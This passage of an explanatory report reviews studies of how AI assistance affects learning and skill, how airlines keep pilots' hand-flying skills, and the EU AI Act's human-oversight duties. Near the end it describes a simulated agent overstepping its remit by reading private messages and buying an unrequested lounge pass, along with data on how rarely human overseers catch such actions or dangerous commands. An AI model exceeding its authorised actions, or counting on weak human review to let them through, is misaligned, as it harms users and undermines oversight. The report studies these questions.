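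*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 people in the US worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. A randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar during the first 12 problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning for the last three problems, which served as the test. The control group did all 15 problems alone. Everyone could skip problems, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. The session took about 13 minutes.

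The second experiment repeated the first with changes, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited (analysed) | 354 (305) | 667 (585) | 201 (168) |
| Practice problems, then test problems | 12, then 3 | 11, then 3 | 5, then 3 |
| Test problems solved after AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
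| Test problems solved by control group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Effect size for accuracy | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Test problems skipped after AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Test problems skipped by control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Effect size for skipping | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

An effect size is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.20 means about 58% of the control group score higher than the average AI user. At −0.45, about 67% do.

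The first experiment may exaggerate the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed people who couldn't do fractions from the control group, but in the AI group such people could pass by copying answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. If the AI group began with the same share of weak participants, about 44 of them remained in the analysis. If none of those 44 solved a test problem, the rest of the AI group solved about 75% of the test problems, no worse than the control group.

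Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the AI, in case the sudden change of screen was distracting. The gap in accuracy shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. The 6-point gap is the most reliable of the three estimates. At that rate, six AI users together solved about one fewer of their 18 test problems than six people in the control group.

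How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this doesn't show that hints are harmless. The 12% who said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the control group, which had no AI either. Not using the AI can't explain that difference, so they were probably better at fractions to begin with. The same may be true of some who asked for hints. The groups did about equally well on three easy problems beforehand, but so few easy problems can't distinguish people who are good at fractions from those who are very good.

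Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so solving one alone feels like more effort than before. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they are capable of.

All three experiments support the claim that people perform worse just after losing AI. The evidence that they stop trying is weaker. Skipping a question reasonably suggests giving up, since there was no penalty for guessing, but there was also no reward for a right answer. People with an exam or a job at stake might try harder. Adults who learned fractions at school can hardly have lost the skill in ten minutes, so the drop probably reflects less effort, missed practice or both. Liu and colleagues did not test anyone again later, so the effect could have worn off within an hour.

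### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested learning more directly by asking 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several jobs at once, which none of them had used. Half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. After working for up to 35 minutes, everyone took a quiz without AI.

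The AI group scored about 50% and the control group about 67%, an effect size of 0.74. The AI group was not clearly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. The biggest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check AI-written code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and the typical AI user only one, so AI users had less practice fixing them.

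Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
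| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. Using AI did not in itself prevent learning. But the groups are tiny, and better programmers may ask better questions. Only the overall comparison between people with and without AI was randomized.

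Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their study did, because agents leave even less for the user to do. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

### School mathematics and management consulting

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam with no help. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor built on the same model, or with only books and notes. The tutor had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

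In practice sessions, students using the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those using books and notes, and students using the tutor scored 127% higher. On the mathematics exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books group, or about 27 points out of 100 instead of 32. The tutor group did about as well as the books group.

The plain chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, but its errors of logic on a practice problem made little difference to how its users did on the matching exam problem. This suggests that it did not harm students mainly by teaching them mistakes. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mostly used the chatbot as a "crutch". The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?" If they are right, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem.

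Students were also poor judges of what they had learned. Those who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Such students may overestimate how well they can manage without AI until they have to work without it.

Adults at work can also do good work with AI while learning little. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a trial at Boston Consulting Group in spring 2024. They gave some consultants ChatGPT and a short training session on it, and trained a control group to use web searches and programming forums. Each consultant then tried two of three data science tasks outside their normal work. The 487 who finished were about half of those the researchers had assigned. Consultants with ChatGPT outscored the control group by 49 percentage points in coding, 20 in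 statistics and 18 in prediction. They did no better than the control group on five questions they answered afterwards without ChatGPT.

They also did no worse, although the control group had been working through the tasks without AI. For a task that someone will do only once, that looks like a good result. It is a problem mainly for employers who take AI-assisted work as a sign that staff are developing. Neely (2026), in *The skill was in the tool, not the person*, says most organisations he works with make this mistake. But five questions don't test learning very thoroughly. One was to give the chance of three heads in three coin tosses, which many consultants presumably knew already.

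Using ChatGPT also made the consultants worse at judging its limits. On problems it could not solve, they rated its chance of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did.

### Evidence that people keep what AI teaches them

Other studies have found that AI helps people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests without AI. Those who had previously been able to use an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain went mainly to people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the AI write for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

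Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, cite a trial in which 194 physics students learned more, in less time, from an AI tutor than from a lesson in class. Its designers built the tutor around active learning, so students had to work through the material. An earlier study of 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, found gains of 17% with mathematics help written by ChatGPT and about 2% with no help. Improving on no help is easier than improving on a textbook or a teacher.

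Some researchers have found neither harm nor benefit after the AI is taken away. Trattner cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's decisions while they had it, with no detectable effect afterwards. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar result for a game, in which AI helped players while it was on but did not reliably improve their later unaided play. Players who often explained their reasoning to the AI did better than people who had never had it, although they may have been more thoughtful players anyway.

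The best evidence that inexperienced staff keep what AI taught them comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support workers. When the AI system went down, those who had been using it kept part of their productivity gain. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that this is because support workers revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacts and then handle the next case. A student who copies an answer gets no such feedback. However, the outages were not a planned test of memory, and all the workers were in one company.

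A three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers was less encouraging about beginners. According to Riva and colleagues, AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers' while they had it, but on a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the seniors and the juniors showed no average gain. Perhaps juniors can tell that a suggested clause looks finished but not, as seniors can, why it is good. Support workers also find out within minutes whether a reply worked, while a weakness in a patent may take years to appear.

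These results conflict less than they seem to. People tend to learn when they still do the thinking and learn little when AI does it for them. Fan calls this a strong candidate explanation, but not an established one. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different tools, but the users still decide how much thinking to do.

### How settings affect practice

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of help to see whether people would ask for less of it. Participants had to put six objects in order from a set of clues. They first worked alone. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI for help, and then everyone worked alone again. Each request revealed the position of one object and cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other, or about 1.5 and 2.7 cents off the participant's bonus.

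The group with cheap help made an average of 6.67 requests, twice as many as the 3.33 in the group with expensive help, and the difference in price was about one cent. The evidence for this is weak, since the whole experiment had only 124 people and chance alone would produce a gap this large somewhat less than one time in ten.

Once help was gone, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had AI and 87 for those who had paid more for it. People who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, while how often they asked made no difference by itself. This too is only an association, because the experiment didn't assign anyone to think first.

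Like a price, a default setting affects how easy it is to get help. An assistant that is already open on the screen takes less effort to use than one behind a menu. If small obstacles really do change how often people ask for help, then a company that turns an assistant on by default also affects how much its users practise, even if they can switch it off.

Bastani and colleagues provide stronger evidence that settings matter, because they randomly assigned the software itself. Compared with students who had books, those whose software gave answers did worse on the exam, but those whose software gave hints did not. A school could make hints the default and let students ask for full answers, and the default effect suggests that many would keep that setting. However, students could get around it by opening a different chatbot on their phones. Hints would also annoy an experienced accountant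 who just wants a routine calculation done.

### Never-skilling and deskilling compared

Never-skilling has much better support than deskilling. The programming and mathematics trials show that people can learn less when they practise with AI, at least when tested straight afterwards. There is some evidence that the effect lasts. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

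Larger and longer studies mostly agree, although they did not assign AI at random. Trattner cites a working paper on 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, which estimates that AI raised homework scores but lowered scores on closed-book exams. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students on a mathematics platform spent less time on problems and learned less in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. According to Fan, heavy reliance on AI predicted smaller skill gains among those who used it instead of practice, but not among those who used it alongside practice.

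No comparable trial shows that experts lose old skills. The main evidence is still the study of Polish endoscopists, whose results have several other possible explanations. In the patent trial, by contrast, senior lawyers did better unaided after three months with AI. But three months may be too short for a loss of skill to appear, and drafting with AI may have kept the lawyers thinking in a way that watching for boxes on a screen does not.

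When deskilling does happen, it is easier to notice than never-skilling. An employer who tests staff every year will see an experienced worker's score fall. A beginner's score will usually rise with or without AI, so the employer can detect never-skilling only by comparing beginners who use AI with people who learned another way, and there is no such group if every trainee uses AI.

A workplace can also lose a skill without any individual losing it. Suppose all 20 people in a department can do a job without AI, and each year one retires and a trainee who never learned to do it that way takes their place. After ten years, only ten people can do the job without AI. The department may notice only when the AI fails or a customer asks for a person to decide the case.

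### What a long-term trial would need

Trattner's plan for testing people who use AI to check claims would work for many other skills. It tests people after a delay and on new material, so they can't just remember an earlier answer. It compares AI users with people who practised without AI, to see whether AI is a worse way to practise, and with people who did not practise at all, to see whether AI users learn anything.

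A trial of deskilling would also have to test experienced people without AI at the start, then repeat the test over a year or two. If their scores fell, the researchers could give them a week of practice and test them again. A quick recovery would suggest a lapse in attention or effort, while a slow one would suggest that they had lost the skill.

The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, researchers need roughly

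n = 16/d²

people in each group. For an effect of 0.20, as in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, that is 400 per group. If a quarter drop out, the researchers must recruit about 530 per group, or more than 1,000 for a simple comparison. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies had fewer than 20 doctors each. Researchers would also have to follow up the people who drop out, because those who struggle most without AI may be the first to leave.

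Keeping people away from AI is difficult even for an hour. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite a stricter warning. The tests would therefore need supervision. Some people may also refuse to take part, as METR found with developers, and few would agree to give up AI for two years. In medicine, if AI helps doctors find more disease, asking them to work without it might also be wrong.

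A more practical trial would let all participants use AI and randomly assign half to practice regularly without it, such as one day a week. It could not measure the full effect of AI, because none of them would go without it entirely. But it would show whether a day a week is enough to preserve a skill, which is what an employer or a hospital most needs to know.

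## How airlines keep pilots able to fly by hand

In the United States, airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's guide *Flightpath Management* (2022). Under the same guide, every pilot should be able to fly by hand at any time, even for an entire flight. Airlines therefore pay pilots to practise a task that machines normally do. This practice seems to keep pilots reasonably good at steering, but the evidence is less reassuring about their ability to navigate and to work out what has gone wrong.

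### What the automation does

An airliner's autopilot moves the controls, and its autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight director calculates the control movements needed and shows them as bars on the pilot's screen. Before departure, the pilots enter the route into a flight management computer as a series of points, with altitudes and speeds. The computer tracks the aircraft's position and guides it from one point to the next. Another system monitors the aircraft for faults and suggests remedies. These systems are traditional automation, not AI agents.

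Pilots can do some of the flying themselves and leave the rest to the automation. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows the flight director's bars steers by hand, but the computer still calculates where to steer. Turning off the flight director too and relying on the basic instruments is called flying on raw data.

Automation can fail or disconnect itself in flight. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, points out that airlines also sometimes send out aircraft with some of their automation not working. An aircraft can't stop in the air for repairs, whereas an office can often stop work until someone repairs its AI agent.

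### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates every task that a machine can do and leaves the operators the rest. The operators then handle the difficult cases without the practice that the easy ones gave them. Most of her examples come from factories and power plants.

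Skills fade without use. When experienced operators change a setting, they make a few small adjustments and the process settles smoothly. Operators who are out of practice overshoot, correct and overshoot again, and can't tell whether the process is faulty or they are handling it badly. They also usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

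Knowledge fades too, and classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute for experience. In 1983 many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, but Bainbridge warned that the next generation would lack that experience, a problem called never-skilling. Operators who took over a plant by hand also used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, which someone taking over in an emergency has no time to do.

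Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and considers more factors, its supervisor can't check each decision and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they rarely have to take over. But if takeovers become ten times rarer, the same amount of practice prevents far fewer accidents, so not every reliable system needs a trained person ready to take over. Practice may be worth the money for an aircraft with 200 people on board, but it is hardly worth it for restaurant bookings.

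### Which skills pilots keep

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with flight management computers. They flew with different amounts of automation, and the researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

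The pilots mostly steered well. As they approached the airport area, they missed 8% of their speed targets with full automation and 15% on raw data, a difference that could be due to chance. They did worse when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

They had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight management computer or deal with faulty instruments:

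| Task | Pilots who made the error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 set the wrong course |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 were miles off |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 went below it |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 did not |
| Flying with a faulty altimeter | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Flying with a faulty heading indicator | 6 left their assigned heading |
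| Flying with no reliable airspeed | 15 set off the stall warning |

Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without any of these errors. With the faulty instruments, almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not compare the bad altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit.

The results fit a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues cite, in which pilots learned to fly on instruments and then stopped flying for four months. Their steering held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position got worse.

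The simulator study can't show how much skill the 16 pilots had lost, because nobody had given them the same test before they got used to automation. The test was also harder than most real flights. The researchers had secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and had told the copilot, who worked for them, not to point out problems.

The researchers also asked the pilots, about every two minutes, what they were thinking about. When the computer navigated, pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps following the computer's work closely helps pilots keep their own skills, much as people in the AI experiments learned more when they still did the thinking. But careful pilots may be better at both following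 the computer and navigating.

### Recent practice and total experience

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave 66 pilots from one airline a difficult test in a Boeing 737 simulator. They had to fly an approach on raw data with one engine out and a crosswind, then abandon the landing. None had failed the regular licence check they had just taken, yet an examiner rated 22% of them as tolerable but weak.

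In the previous month, the pilots had averaged 25 flights but only about three long approaches by hand. Pilots who had flown more of these approaches by hand held their speed more steadily (a correlation of −0.44 with variation in speed). Total flying hours made no measurable difference, so time spent watching an autopilot may do little for a pilot's hand-flying skill.

Ebbatson found that 12 of 74 performance measures were linked to recent hand flying. Chance alone would produce about four such links, so some of the weaker ones are probably not real, but the result for speed is strong enough to take seriously. It's less clear that practice improved performance, since good pilots may choose to fly by hand more often.

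*Flying the Needles* (2016) reached a similar conclusion with a larger sample of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, who flew an approach on raw data. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

These findings are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who found steering better preserved, because Casner's team counted only large errors while Ebbatson measured small variations. Pilots who rarely fly by hand seem to become less precise rather than forget how to do it.

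### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet while the captain was resting. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although the speed displays had at first been wrong for only about a minute.

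France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Their stall exercises had taken place at about 10,000 feet, and they had known the stalls were coming. They seem never to have learned the skill, rather than to have lost it. Pilots also get little chance to practise hand flying at cruising altitude on ordinary flights, because aircraft flying 1,000 feet apart must use an autopilot.

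The crash also shows the limits of practice. The copilot at the controls had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed four months earlier, yet neither copilot called for the procedure it taught. According to the BEA, crews knew the scenario in advance, so the exercise did not prepare them for the shock of a real failure.

Lack of practice was only one of several causes. The crew got no clear message that the computers had detected conflicting speeds. The flight director's bars vanished and reappeared, and may have encouraged the copilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell very low and started again when he lowered the nose, so the right action could have seemed wrong. The investigation can't show that more hand flying would have saved the aircraft, and one crash can't show how often pilots lack these skills or how many accidents automation prevents.

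### What the rules require

In both the United States and the EU, airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they can do in an approved simulator. These rules count landings rather than time spent flying by hand, so an experienced crew can satisfy them without practising the skills that matter in an emergency. The Air France copilots had made six and seven landings in the previous three months. One of them had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to keep his licence for that type of aircraft current.

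US training rules are more specific. Airlines must train pilots to recover from stalls and other dangerous positions, fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, and fly an approach by hand after an engine failure. Pilots must also practise departures and arrivals by hand.

Hand flying on ordinary flights is voluntary in both places. The FAA's guide encourages airlines to let pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, with different combinations of automation switched off. It leaves the decision on each flight to the captain, who has to consider the weather, traffic and tiredness. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Staff at MedTech Corp met their AI quota with pointless queries, which suggests that this advice is sensible.

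EASA is more cautious. It also encourages hand flying when feasible, but wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots should practise with passengers on board. Ebbatson describes an Airbus crew that chose to fly an approach to Nottingham East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather. The crew selected the wrong settings, the pilot could not steady the aircraft, and its tail struck the runway. Investigators partly blamed the pilot's poor manual flying. More practice might have prevented the accident, but it happened on the kind of flight pilots use to practise. Several pilots told Ebbatson that this put them in a "catch 22".

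### Whether airlines follow the guidance

According to EASA, some European airlines require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Some pilots who want to practise may therefore not be allowed to. Neither regulator's document gives the number of airlines that follow its advice.

Pilots' own reports suggest that they practise the easier skills most. In the study by Casner and colleagues, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to stay in practice, but only two also turned off the flight director. None practised navigating without the flight management computer, although they made many of their errors in navigation. These figures predate the current guidance, so habits may have improved.

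The evidence that practice works is also uneven. Pilots who have flown by hand recently tend to fly more smoothly, but none of these studies randomly assigned pilots to practise more. The results for diagnosing faults are discouraging. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the faults no better than the others. Seven pilots are too few to show whether such training helps, but the Air France crash is further reason for doubt. The FAA now recommends unexpected exercises as well as familiar ones, which seems right, though instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.

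### What practice costs

The figures in this example are illustrative assumptions, not airline data. Suppose an airline gives its pilots two extra simulator sessions a year, with two pilots in each session:

| Cost of one session | Amount |
|---|---|
| Simulator, 4 hours at $500 | $2,000 |
| Instructor, 4 hours at $150 | $600 |
| Two pilots, 6 hours each at $200, including briefings | $2,400 |
| Total | $5,000 |

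Each session costs $2,500 per pilot, so two cost $5,000 a year. If each pilot flies 600 hours a year, in a crew of two with 150 passengers, the extra practice costs

(2 × $5,000)/(600 × 150) = $0.11

per passenger for each hour of flight, or 22 cents for a two-hour trip. Few passengers would notice. An airline with 1,000 pilots would notice the $5 million a year, however, and might hesitate to spend it if its rivals did not. A rule that applies to every airline removes that disadvantage.

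Practice on ordinary flights is cheaper still, because an aircraft flown by hand lands at about the same time. Office work is different. If AI makes someone k times as fast and they spend a share f of their working time without it, their output falls by

f(1 − 1/k).

For example, a clerk who handles 60 cases a day with AI and 20 without it would lose 13% of their weekly output by working unaided one day in five. With one unaided day a month, the loss would be about 3%. The loss grows as AI gets faster, but it can never exceed the share of time set aside for practice.

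### What clerks, programmers and consumers lack

Airlines can keep pilots in practice because several things support it at once. Few of them exist for other people who hand work to AI agents:

| What supports pilots' practice | Clerks | Programmers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence that depends on practice and regular checks | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| A safe place to practise | Old cases with known answers | Test copies of software | Old bills, but usually nobody to check the result |
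| A regulator that can require training | In some industries | In some safety-critical work | No |
| Shared reports on accidents | Rarely | Some companies publish reports on failures | Rarely |
| Someone else who pays | The employer, if it chooses to | The employer, if it chooses to | No |

Simulator practice is probably the easiest of these methods to copy. An employer could give a claims clerk 20 old cases, some with known mistakes, and see how many the clerk handles correctly without AI. Programmers could repair old faults in a test copy of their company's software. The exercises should include cases the AI got wrong, because the pilots' results suggest that people need more practice at spotting and diagnosing faults than at routine work.

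Airlines' motivation to keep pilots in practice is harder to copy. When a pilot lacks skill, hundreds of people can die and investigators publish the reasons, whereas if a clerk misses an AI agent's mistake, one customer may lose $400 and never find out why. An employer that saves money by cutting practice may not notice the harm for years. Doctors are more like pilots, since they are licensed and their mistakes can be serious, but hospitals rarely require them to practise without AI.

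Even airlines, which keep hand flying as a fallback, don't let passengers choose a flight without the autopilot, and few passengers would want one.

Consumers have to organise their own practice. Someone whose agent checks every household bill could spend half an hour on each of two bills a year without its help, then compare the results with the agent's. Looking at the agent's answer first would take less time but remove most of the practice.

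## The overseer's power not to use the system in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to appoint overseers who can reject a system's output, stop the system or decide not to use it in a given case. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act requires overseers to be competent but does not mention practice, as the rules for pilots do. Studies of people who check AI suggest that overseers will miss many mistakes, especially if they must approve many routine actions.

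### What the Act requires

An AI system counts as high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or has one of the uses the Act lists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives hiring, credit scoring and public administration as examples. The list includes decisions on welfare benefits but not tasks like ordering phone chargers, so these rules don't cover most consumer agents.

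Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that builds a high-risk system must supply it in a form that enables the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
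- bring the system to a safe stop

The overseer's power not to use the system is broad, because Article 14 doesn't list acceptable reasons. The person affected by the decision doesn't share this power, so a benefits claimant cannot use Article 14 to demand a decision made without AI, although Article 22 of the GDPR may entitle them to a human review.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the organisation that uses the system its own duties. It must choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. An office that marked down caseworkers each time they overrode the system would struggle to show that the caseworkers had this authority. The organisation must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it presents a risk, and tell people when a system with one of the listed uses helps make decisions about them.

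### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start of both articles to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It cites late technical standards and countries' delays in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules. The duty to appoint competent overseers is unchanged in the amended text, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces.

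The duties start in December 2027. If a company begins selling a hiring system before then, neither the company nor the employers who use it have to comply unless the design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A benefits office could therefore install a system in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years before either article applied.

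The July regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support this understanding.

### A benefits decision that goes wrong

To correct an AI system, someone has to notice the error, work out the right answer and keep the work going while the system is off. Each of these takes skill, as a hypothetical case illustrates.

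Suppose a city's benefits office uses AI to recommend decisions on housing support. A claimant leaves one cleaning job on 10 March and starts another the next day. The system finds wages from both employers, treats both jobs as ongoing and calculates the claimant's income as €2,300 a month, when it is €1,200. It recommends stopping a payment of €450 a month. The caseworker sees an income above the limit, the correct rule and an "Approve" button.

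The arithmetic is right, so the caseworker will notice the error only by doubting the income figure. A caseworker who has decided hundreds of claims by hand has probably seen wages overlap when a claimant changed jobs and will check the dates, but one who has only ever approved recommendations has little reason to.

The caseworker then has to work out what the claimant is owed, which means knowing which month's income counts and how to treat holiday pay from the old job. A caseworker who is out of practice may restore the full €450 when the right amount is €390, and the claimant later has to repay the difference. Or they may ask the system to recalculate, and it uses the same wrong income. Many pilots in the simulator study had similar trouble working out which instrument to trust.

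If other claims contain the same fault, the office may have to suspend the system. Claims would keep arriving, and staff would have to gather the evidence, apply the rules and write the reasons themselves. If they no longer know how, stopping the system would leave thousands of people without rent money, so the overseer's power to stop it is only formal.

Being good at one of these steps doesn't make up for being bad at another. If caseworkers notice 60% of wrong recommendations and work out the right answer in 80% of those cases, they correct 48% of the errors. If they notice only 15%, they correct 12%, and they could correct no more than 15% even if they always worked out the right answer.

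### How many errors people catch

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 US residents from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI system allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

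| | Approved every action | AI screened actions first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests to approve | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Even people who saw every action allowed 40% of those that nobody had asked for. Some of these were probably welcome. For example, most people allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that call, the share falls to 32%. No real money or messages were at risk, so people may have been less careful than usual.

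Those who set their own rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, since Yan recruited extra people for that group later. But the result suggests that people who are given the power to refuse may not use it.

Professional programmers may do no better. In August 2026, Anthropic began having an AI system screen the commands of its coding agent, Claude Code, by default on most plans, instead of asking the user each time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of requests. Most requests were probably safe, so that figure alone is weak evidence. In a more worrying test, according to Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and the AI system caught 89%. People blocked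 about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has an interest in this result, because customers get more out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask.

Other studies found smaller problems. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment on identifying things with AI advice, 9.0% of the general public and 3.9% of people at West Point, the US military academy, switched from their own answer to a wrong one the AI recommended. Training may explain the gap, but the groups also differ in many other ways. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other studies used paid online participants who judged matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a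 convicted person would reoffend.

This is encouraging for a benefits office, whose caseworkers know the subject and have a reason to care. But they are also likely to be busy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Many offices would let staff approve a recommendation with one click but require a written reason to override it, which makes approval the default.

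### Approval fatigue and the moral crumple zone

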